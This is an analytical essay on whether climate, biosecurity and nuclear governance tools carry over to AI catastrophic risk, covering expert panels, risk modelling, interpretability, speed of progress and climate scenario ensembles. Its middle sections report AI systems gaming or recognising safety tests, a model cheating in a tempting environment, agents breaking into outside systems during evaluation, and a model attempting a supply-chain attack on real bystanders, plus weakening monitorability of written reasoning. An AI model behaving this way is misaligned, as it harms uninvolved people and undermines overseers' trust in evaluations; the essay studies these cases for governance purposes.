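# Whether governance tools transfer between climate, biosecurity and AI catastrophic risk

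## What it means to move a governance tool from one risk to another

A governance tool is a method, rule or institution that people use to foresee, measure or limit a risk. Climate policy's tools include sets of emissions scenarios, economic models of warming and a standing scientific panel. Biosecurity, the work of preventing dangerous outbreaks, has others, such as graded safety levels for laboratories and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Since the late 2010s, governments, researchers and AI company executives have proposed using many of these tools on artificial intelligence. Transfer means using a tool built for one risk on another. The risks covered here are catastrophic, meaning they involve possible harm on a global scale, up to and including human extinction. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, set the threshold at any risk that could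 plausibly kill a tenth or more of the world's population.

One such proposal, "an IPCC for AI", has been made repeatedly under nearly the same name. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988, gathers the published science on climate change and reports what is and isn't known, but does no research of its own. In 2018 France and Canada set out to create an International Panel on AI, and France pitched it to other countries at a Montreal conference as an IPCC of AI. Eline Chivot (2018), in *French Proposal for an "IPCC of AI"*, objected almost at once that such a panel would hurt international cooperation. The body that eventually launched had 15 founding members and aimed to bridge "the gap between theory and practice on AI policy", according to Science Business in *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*, which is a reasonable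 aim but different from the IPCC's job of reporting the state of the science.

The call came again in October 2023, when Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023) for a panel that would regularly report which AI models exist, what they can do and where they might be in three years. Eight days later they and five others, including Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, published design principles for the panel in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (2023). The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington office, appointed its 40 members the following February. The panel's creation did not settle who should do this work. *NeurIPS should lead scientific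 consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, should do it.

In 2023 Suleyman and Schmidt proposed a body that would do the IPCC's work but be run by researchers, with no diplomats. The IPCC itself is made up of 195 governments, which approve its summaries line by line, as Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025) describe in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*. Whether the proposed body would be an improvement or just a different institution with a familiar name depends on which features of the IPCC make it effective. The same question applies to every other tool people want to borrow. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, trace the IPCC's own design to a UN committee on atomic radiation that dates from 1955.

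### The three domains

Climate change comes from greenhouse gases, most of them from burning fossil fuels. Almost everyone contributes to it, but in very unequal shares. The gases and the damage both build up over decades, and scientists can track them with published data. When Rhodes and Kemp first wrote their survey, in 2019, projections of warming by 2100 ran from 2.0 to 4.9 °C, a wide range for such a well-studied risk. The extreme outcomes, in which part of the climate system passes a tipping point and changes abruptly, are the hardest to predict.

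A biological catastrophe is caused by a pathogen or a toxin, and there may be nobody to blame. The World Health Organization places biological risks on a spectrum from natural outbreaks through laboratory accidents to deliberate attack. Rhodes and Kemp add two kinds in between: natural risks that people drive, such as drug-resistant microbes, and well-intentioned releases that have bad results. An epidemic can cross the world in weeks. Health agencies' surveillance networks may detect one early, but only after it has begun. A weapons programme is harder to detect because legitimate and illegitimate laboratories can use the same equipment, and the treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspection regime.

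With AI, people disagree about the cause itself. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, said in July 2026 that science cannot guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users" (*UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, Xinhua, 2026). Harm from AI on its own would mean loss of control, which the panel defines as a situation where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. That definition comes from a brief the UN summarised in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel wrote the brief after AI agents, which take actions through software as well as answering questions, broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face while under evaluation at OpenAI. Salvaggio (2026) complains in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases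 Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. This dispute affects the choice of tool, because somebody who mainly fears malicious users will want checks on customers, while somebody who blames the developers will want rules for developers.

AI also develops quickly, and a UN panel estimates that the complexity of the tasks it can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). Developers, mostly private firms, are best placed to see a new danger. Policymakers face what specialists call the evidence dilemma, in which they need good evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, acting may no longer help. This problem is worse for some risks than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of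 more than 100 experts, rates the evidence on cybersecurity and AI-generated media as robust, while the evidence on dangers that depend on future capabilities comes only from modelling, laboratory work and theory.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Anyone can download, run and alter it, so its maker cannot recall it. *Compute* means the computing operations used to train or run a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute requires chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count, so regulating compute appeals to people used to regulating uranium or coal.

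### Copying, adapting and learning from failure

"Transfer" covers three different activities. Nuclear policy offers a clear example of each, because many people have tried to apply it to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so.

The most literal way to move a governance tool is to copy its design, rebuilding an institution or method with its main parts intact. An "IAEA for AI" would copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Most of the analyses that Hatz reviews stress the limits of this approach. The agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules, and software is harder to monitor than nuclear material.

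Adapting a function means keeping what a governance tool does but changing how it does it. Nuclear non-proliferation works partly by controlling fissile material, which every nuclear bomb requires. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz discusses, apply that logic to AI chips. They acknowledge that the parallel is limited because chips aren't radioactive, which makes them harder to detect, and because publishing a trained model's weights has no nuclear equivalent.

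Learning from a failure is another kind of transfer, in which only the reason for the failure carries over. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have run all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in the review, conclude that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that freezes one country's lead.

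These activities require very different amounts of similarity between the two domains. Copying a tool requires a lot, while learning from a failure requires only that its cause be present in both. Hatz makes a strong case that critics of the nuclear analogy miss this when they call the comparison useless because AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies develop it and it changes quickly. Hatz argues that writers mostly use the comparison in ways that don't depend on resemblance. They borrow vocabulary, as when Hendrycks and colleagues turn mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the idea that states could deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening each other's AI infrastructure. They also collect warnings and use the radical proposals of the 1940s to make ambitious ideas for AI respectable. On this view, finding that a nuclear policy would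 fail for AI is a useful result.

This seems right, with two reservations. First, Hatz included only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations from it, so the sample leans toward people who already thought the comparison worth making. Second, a government that wants to screen orders or set a threshold next year needs a tool it can copy or adapt, which a vocabulary or a bolder imagination doesn't provide. Hatz accepts that direct transfer requires close similarity.

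People may choose a precedent for reasons other than fit. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of how people reason about AI governance, classifies two of its participants' habits as bounded rationality, the shortcuts people take when a problem is too big to think through. They reason by analogy with other technologies and institutions, and they reuse existing procedures, offices and templates because that means less new work. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) grants that such borrowing is a normal way for institutions to learn and often succeeds, but describes an "analogy trap" in which AI strains every inherited framework. Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them into five groups, according to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025). He thinks none of the competing labels is strictly right or wrong, but that the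 choice among them can still influence policy, according to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*. If he is right, asking what a particular tool needs in order to work is more useful than asking whether AI is "like" climate change.

### Whether climate policy has anything to teach

Several writers from the climate side think AI policy is ignoring thirty years of relevant experience. Climate negotiators have dealt with scientific uncertainty, free riders and decisions that are hard to reverse, and AI policymakers now face the same problems with less time. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) draws a positive lesson from climate change, that a shared scientific picture is an important first step toward collective action. More often the lessons are negative. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) argues that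 the international AI summits should learn from the annual UN climate conferences, whose 2015 Paris commitments have failed to avert global warming. *Notes from the other existential risk* lists the climate movement's mistakes, including assuming that China would wreck climate efforts. China now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels, and the essay argues that people are making a similar argument about China and AI. Such lessons need care, because China had a commercial reason to make solar panels, and that gives it no particular motive to restrain AI.

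The opposite complaint is that the parallels are true but of little use. Someone who accepts that both problems involve deep uncertainty, global coordination and a lot of politics learns that acting wisely will be hard, which they probably suspected, but not what to do differently. I think this is a fair criticism of much of the writing, but it doesn't apply to lessons about specific mechanisms. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, while the Paris Agreement has no comparable penalty for leaving. That difference is useful to someone deciding whether an AI treaty should restrict trade with non-members.

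Rhodes and Kemp raise the more awkward problem that a tool may not work even for the risk it was designed for. They reviewed the governance of eight catastrophic hazards and found most of it fragmented, weakly enforced or missing. Climate change has treaties, funds and a scientific panel, yet emissions remained on course for dangerous warming. The main climate agreements focus on average outcomes and have no mechanism for responding quickly to a tipping point. The biological weapons treaty had a support unit of three people, while the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban has about 500 staff and inspects facilities. The exception is ozone, whose treaties they judge effective.

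The survey's AI chapter is badly out of date. It describes the development of highly capable AI as ungoverned, which was fair in 2019, before there was a UN panel or an EU law on AI. The findings on climate and biology have aged better, but the survey maps institutions and doesn't estimate how much worse things would be without them. A treaty can miss its target and still have done a lot of good. Even so, anyone who proposes a biological weapons convention for AI should specify whether the proposal includes the convention's three-person office.

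### Testing a tool's assumptions

One way to test whether a governance tool can transfer is to list what it assumes about the world, then check whether each assumption holds in its original domain and in the new one.

Probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear industry uses to estimate the chance of a disaster, shows how the test runs. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, date its first large-scale use to a US study of reactor safety in 1975. Analysts break an accident into smaller events, give each a probability and combine them. With invented numbers: if a cooling pipe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking in a given year, and emergency cooling fails 1 time in 100 when a pipe breaks, the yearly chance of core damage by this route is

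1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

The analysts do the same for every other route and add up the results.

The method assumes that analysts can list nearly all the routes in advance, that there is enough experience to put a probability on each event, and that analysts know how failures depend on one another. The 1 in 100 above is wrong if whatever breaks the pipe also tends to wreck the emergency cooling.

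In nuclear power, the first two assumptions hold fairly well, because engineers know a reactor's components and how they fail. The assumption about dependence holds less well. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators.

Jackson and colleagues point out that frontier models have general-purpose abilities, operate in open-ended environments, can fail in ways that hide the error, and have opaque decision logic. Nobody can list all the routes to failure for these systems, and there is little failure history from which to estimate the probabilities, so copying the tool unchanged fails the test.

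Adapting a tool to another risk might preserve only part of it. Wisakanto and colleagues keep the step-by-step tracing from hazard to harm, and they look for hazards by working systematically through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the outside world. But they report broad bands of risk, with the assumptions written out, where a nuclear analyst would give a point estimate. Their version therefore lacks the precise number that a nuclear regulator could compare with a limit. Jackson and colleagues list the validation of AI risk models among the open problems.

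## How AI differs from climate and biology as something to govern

A feature of AI counts against borrowing a governance tool from climate or biology only if the tool's original domain lacks that feature. Probabilistic risk assessment fits AI badly because nobody can list a model's failures in advance or explain most of its decisions. People who doubt that tools transfer usually add that AI improves too fast for regulators and that private companies build it. All of this is at least partly true, but tools built for climate or biology may already handle the same difficulties. Oil companies are private too, and an epidemic can grow much faster than AI improves.

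### Opacity

When a bank's software rejects a loan, an engineer can open the code and find the rule responsible. The code of a language model contains no such rules. It describes how to multiply an input by billions of numbers, called weights, and how to adjust those numbers during training. The weights start out random. The training program has the model predict the next word of a text, measures the error and adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced it. After training on trillions of words, the model can write a sonnet or find a software bug, although nobody wrote instructions for either. An engineer with full access can read every weight, but it is much harder to say which weights made the model refuse a request, or how it will respond to a request that nobody has tried.

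Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a network do. Neurons, small units that each add up weighted inputs and pass on a number, are the obvious place to start, but for years the results were discouraging. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a 2023 OpenAI project found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network short of neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Many researchers therefore gave up on neurons and trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts in the first.

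Several groups argued in 2026 that the field had given up too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described about as compactly with neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and each sign counts as a "neuron pole". Cammarata, who started the 2023 project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that seem to respond to a jumble of things started with one idea and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis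 and warns that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single thing.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, got a compatible result with a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model, for example, adds the name "John" both when the text concerns a password cracker called John the Ripper and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel, so what seem to be two functions are one. Facts were still spread over many neurons, though mostly over neurons that represent related concepts.

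AI models are hard to interpret partly because they have so many neurons. Goodfire's technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes these neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at any moment. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested this on 23 open models by counting how many neurons each one needs per token (a word or piece of a word) to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Individual neurons may therefore be interpretable, but the number to interpret keeps growing. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), also on LessWrong, points out that nobody outside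 the leading companies knows whether interpretability methods work on those companies' unpublished architectures, though at least some of the work probably carries over.

These results weaken the claim that networks are unreadable in principle, but they don't yet let regulators predict how a whole model will behave, as regulators want to do. Biologists face a very similar limit. They can sequence a virus's entire genome and know what many of its genes do, but they still need experiments and case counts to learn how easily a new strain spreads between people. Biosecurity therefore relies on lists of organisms that have already proved dangerous. Climate scientists are in a better position because the basic physics is public and they wrote the equations in their models themselves.

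For now, inspectors mostly rely on models' written reasoning, which is easier to read than their neurons. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check it for signs of trouble. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) track the properties that make such monitoring work for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. They report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they expected. One measure is how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing anything down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got past about six minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Written reasoning became a less complete record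 in 2026, even as neurons became easier to read.

### A subject that reacts to being measured

AI models can often distinguish a test from real use, an ability called *evaluation awareness*, so they could behave differently when tested, whereas the atmosphere doesn't respond to being measured. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by asking 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from an evaluation (413 did) or real use (333 did). The models' AUROC scores, which give the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing earns 0.5. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported one research lab's findings that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness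 to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

Models also consider whether they are being tested when no researcher has asked them to. In December 2026 the UK AISI reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of runs. 凤凰网 also carries this figure. The figure alone does not show that the evaluation was unreliable, because a model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts the result only if it changes how the model behaves.

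Anthropic's own figure is more relevant because it measures how often awareness of a test affected the model's choices. Investigators with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed audit transcripts, and a judge scored how far that awareness shaped a concrete choice. It did so in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36% for three other recent Claude models. In another LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company doesn't say in which direction the choices shifted, or how far. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether the safety results overstate or understate the model's safety.

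Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews one study in which models that mentioned a test behaved much as they otherwise did, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The most informative comparison, from OpenAI, is *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compares six models' behaviour in safety evaluations with their behaviour in comparable decisions in real use. All six behaved worse in the evaluations, whereas people usually fear that models will behave better when tested. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one, and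 true and false descriptions of the purpose shifted the results in opposite directions.

A small experiment from the same month suggests that newer models may be more sensitive to being told they are in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took an environment that tempts models to cheat and added one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor cheated in 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It also doesn't quite contradict OpenAI's result, because the model learns from the added line both that there is a test and what it measures.

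A model that thinks it is in a test may also behave worse. During one of the UK AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation.

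When a model recognises a test, the resulting bias may run in either direction, and its size seems to depend on the model and on what the model takes the test to be about. This makes it harder for an evaluator to allow for than a bias that always ran one way. At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Hua and colleagues, whose work the *Calibrated Instrument* paper also reviews, demonstrated a partial remedy. They trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations until it acted in a test as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals.

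The nearest precedent comes from car pollution. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could detect an official emissions test. The pollution controls worked fully during the test, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison makes the same kind of check for AI, but OpenAI holds the records of how people use its models, whereas any researcher can rent a car. Evaluation awareness can also emerge in training without anyone intending it, while Volkswagen's test-detecting routine was written by engineers, so other engineers could find and remove it.

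### Speed

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which players must discover the rules of small interactive environments. People could solve all of the environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize. Scores rose similarly on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best model scored about 5% when the set launched in July 2025, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

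These look like sudden jumps, but a steady trend can produce the same pattern. The usual measure of the trend is the length of task that AI can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. The estimate of a doubling every four to seven months refers to this length, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) takes it from a study of certain software tasks. If *d* is the doubling time in months, the growth over a year is

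2^(12/*d*),

which comes to about 3.3 times for a doubling time of seven months and 8 times for four.

Suppose the easiest problem on a test would take a person two hours and the hardest eight. A model that can handle one-hour tasks scores zero. After one doubling it can just manage the easiest problem, and after two more it can solve them all. At the rates above, the score stays at zero for four to seven months and then climbs to 100% in another eight to fourteen, although the underlying ability has grown at the same rate throughout.

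The FrontierMath result, which took fourteen months, fits this picture fairly well. ARC-AGI-3 fits less easily. Task length at those rates would grow between 2.2 and 4 times in eight months, so a steady trend explains the result only if most of the environments are of similar difficulty. They may be, but it is also possible that developers found a better method, or that progress on puzzles doesn't follow the trend for software. Two scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. A steep trend is still the better default explanation, because scores on the other tests that the United Nations panel plots over more than two years also rise steeply. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions chosen to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of research on more than 30 systems, also calls the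 pace extraordinary.

Knowing that the trend is steady is of limited help to a regulator, because a particular behaviour may appear between one version and the next even while general ability rises smoothly. Peralice's result, if it holds up, is an example. Fable 5.1 barely responded to the extra line, but Fable 5.2 responded strongly, four days after peralice had described the ability as one models lacked.

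Climate change, like AI, combines gradual growth with thresholds that are hard to locate. Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, and at some level of warming that nobody can specify exactly, an ice sheet passes a tipping point beyond which its loss continues even if temperatures stop rising. But a large ice sheet takes centuries or longer to melt, while a company can release a new AI model to millions of people in a day, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

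Outbreaks can move faster than AI, though. In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, cases in many countries doubled every few days. No legislature works at that speed, so health authorities depend on plans, stocks and emergency powers prepared in advance, and an AI regulator could do the same. But biology offers no model for replacing the tests themselves every year. Laboratories could use much the same kind of coronavirus test for years, and a thermometer from 1950 still works. After fourteen months, Tier 4 could no longer separate a very good model from a better one. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 and it entered into force in August 2024, so ChatGPT arrived while legislators were still drafting. A rule that names a particular test or score will probably be out of date before anyone enforces it.

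### Private development

Private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the United Nations panel. American institutions produced 59 of the year's notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. So a few firms decide what data to train on, which safeguards to add and when a model is safe enough to release.

According to the panel, the law requires AI developers to disclose some information, but government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Developers also largely design the evaluations of their own models. Several have begun to hold back models that exceed their risk limits, but they set those limits themselves and nobody outside verifies them. Private companies also make aircraft and medicines, but regulators in those industries can demand standardised evidence from independent testers. The panel concludes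 that without an equivalent for AI, assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill.

Climate policymakers have faced this problem before. Exxon's scientists studied global warming from the 1970s, and *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) found that 63 to 83% of the projections those scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 proved accurate. In public, the company cast doubt on climate models. That probably delayed policy, but it couldn't keep the science secret, because anyone could study the atmosphere. Charles Keeling had been measuring atmospheric carbon dioxide from a Hawaiian volcano since 1958. Outsiders have no comparable way to study an unreleased AI model. Much of the evidence on evaluation awareness above comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and outsiders learned of it because the companies published it.

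Private DNA synthesis firms are more like AI companies in some ways, since they also hold information that governments lack, such as who ordered what. But a government can check on a DNA supplier by placing an order, because it knows which sequence it requested and whether the supplier should have filled the order. An outsider who sends requests to a chatbot learns how it answers them but nothing about the more capable model that the company may be using internally.

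Outsiders can inspect open-weight models more freely than other models, which is why so much of the neuron research uses Qwen, Llama and Gemma. But open-weight models are also the hardest to restrain. The United Nations panel rates the developer's ability to limit their misuse as "almost none".

Companies can give outsiders access to their systems without publishing model weights. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Two researchers, from METR and from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks with deep access testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They could not have done this through a public product, and the test was short enough to repeat. But OpenAI granted the access voluntarily, and its competitors don't have to do the same. Legislatures could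 end much of this secrecy by requiring access, as they have done for medicines, though no law can make an opaque network easier to understand.

### The missing loss record

Insurers can price fire cover because they have records of houses burning down every year. AI catastrophe has no such record, and the methods that come closest to making up for this don't handle AI well. Jackson and colleagues describe one from cybersecurity, Factor Analysis of Information Risk, which splits a risk into how often attacks come, how vulnerable the target is and how much a successful attack costs. It gives each part a range of probabilities and combines them by running many random trials. Its designers assumed human attackers, whose abilities change fairly slowly. It doesn't account for an AI system that attacks on its own, or for a new model that suddenly makes an old weakness easy to exploit.

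Climate and biology also lack a record of their worst cases. Nobody has seen an engineered pandemic or an industrial economy going through 4 °C of warming. But both fields have a long series of smaller disasters to reason from, although extrapolating from these to a catastrophe is risky. Climate researchers have records of losses from storms, heatwaves and failed harvests, along with evidence of how the planet behaved when it was warmer. Biologists have the 1918 influenza, which killed tens of millions of people, and accidents such as the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory, which killed more than 60.

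The record of AI incidents is thinner than the records for climate and biology, and harder to measure on a single scale. The United Nations panel reports documented deaths linked to chatbots that reinforce whatever a user believes, and criminal use of AI in cyberattacks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep databases of incidents, and EU rules will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious ones. These records are useful, but analysts can learn very little from a death linked to a chatbot about the chance that humans lose control of an autonomous system. The entries also become outdated quickly, since a year later the leading systems may handle tasks three to eight times as long.

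Jackson and colleagues see some promise in Bayesian networks, which show how one event makes another more likely and let analysts revise each probability as evidence comes in. Because there have been so few losses to learn from, most of that evidence has to come from expert judgement, near misses and test results. Experts find it hard to give well-calibrated numbers, so analysts have to rely heavily on the tests, but the newest models are the best at detecting when they are being tested.

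## Scenario ensembles: from emissions pathways to AI futures

Planners who have no record of past catastrophes to extrapolate from can describe several futures and check how a policy would fare in each. Climate researchers have built the most elaborate version of this method. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) defines a scenario as a plausible account of the future based on a coherent set of assumptions. A scenario ensemble is a set of such accounts, often run through several models, that spans the uncertainty. Epidemiologists adapted the method during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments and think tanks have written ensembles for AI since 2023, and one think tank cites the climate scenarios as a model.

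### From a story to a temperature

Most current climate scenarios draw on the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five narratives of how societies might develop this century. SSP1 describes a turn to sustainability, SSP2 a continuation of present trends, SSP3 rivalry between regions, SSP4 deep inequality, and SSP5 fast growth powered by fossil fuels. Demographers and economists then project population and income for each narrative.

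Modelling teams enter these figures into integrated assessment models (IAMs), which combine models of the economy and energy system with a simple climate model, and calculate emissions and land use up to 2100. Several teams attempt each scenario, and the organisers choose one run, called the marker, to represent it. They adjust the marker so that it starts from countries' actual emissions, then pass it to climate modelling groups. Those groups run it through Earth system models, which simulate the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. These models need so much computing time that the organisers can request only a handful of scenarios. Each group should ideally repeat a scenario at least five times from slightly different starting conditions, so that researchers can distinguish the effect of emissions from natural variation. Specialists in floods or harvests then use the simulated climate to estimate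 damage.

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) coordinates the climate runs, and its seventh phase, CMIP7, will supply the next IPCC assessment. The marker for its High scenario starts from SSP3, a story in which nationalism revives, countries raise trade barriers, and climate policy collapses. GCAM, an IAM, turns this story into emissions of 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (GtCO2) a year in 2100, about a third more than today. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran these emissions through a simple climate model and got 3.3 °C of warming in 2100 relative to the late nineteenth century.

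The teams could have used SSP5, which they found led to similar, often slightly higher, emissions, but they preferred SSP3 because a divided world would find it harder to adapt. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so its effect on the climate depends on how much people emit and hardly at all on who emits it or why. The same climate simulation can therefore be used with many socioeconomic scenarios.

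Van Vuuren and colleagues also asked the IAM teams to ignore the effects of warming on people and ecosystems, because other researchers will add those effects later and would otherwise count them twice. The High scenario is therefore plausible only if we assume that more than 3 °C of warming does not harm the economy that causes it.

### The CMIP7 set

The seven scenarios are named for their emissions. The temperatures below are Hausfather's medians, with the range covering 90% of his runs in brackets. Results from the full Earth system models may differ.

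| Scenario | Story | Emissions path | GtCO2 a year in 2100 | Warming in 2100 (°C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | SSP3 | As high as plausible, with climate policy rolled back | 55 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | SSP5 | High until mid-century, then net zero by 2100 | −1 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | SSP2 | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 34 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | SSP2 | Medium until 2040, then a fall to net zero | −9 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
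| Low | SSP2 | Warming likely stays below 2 °C | −9 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
| Very Low | SSP1 | As little overshoot of 1.5 °C as plausible | −6 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |
| Low-to-Negative | SSP2 | A larger overshoot, then large-scale carbon removal | −25 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |

The medians range from 1.6 to 3.3 °C, compared with 1.5 to 4.7 °C in the previous generation. The bottom rose slightly because the old lowest path assumed emissions would start falling in 2020, and they didn't. The top fell by 1.4 °C. The highest scenarios in the three previous generations all reached between 4.6 and 4.9 °C, so this is the first real drop in two decades.

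The old top scenario, SSP5-8.5, combined the SSP5 story with a radiative forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre, which is the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other pollutants trap. Its predecessor, RCP8.5, reached the same forcing with a large, poor population instead of a small, rich one. SSP5-8.5 ends the century at about 126 GtCO2 a year, more than twice the new High scenario, which would require a century dominated by coal. Van Vuuren and colleagues now call emissions on that scale implausible, citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent emissions. Hausfather adds that coal use has levelled off worldwide and that clean energy attracts more than $2 trillion of investment a year, so even repealing climate policies wouldn't bring back that much coal.

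Only part of the drop reflects real progress. SSP5-8.5 is about 1.7 °C warmer than the path current policies imply, and Hausfather attributes roughly 0.7 °C of that gap to progress. The rest exists because SSP5-8.5 was never very likely. Critics had questioned it and RCP8.5 in print since at least 2017, but both stayed in heavy use. Even the new High scenario would require burning considerably more fossil fuel than today's known reserves, though less than geologists think exists.

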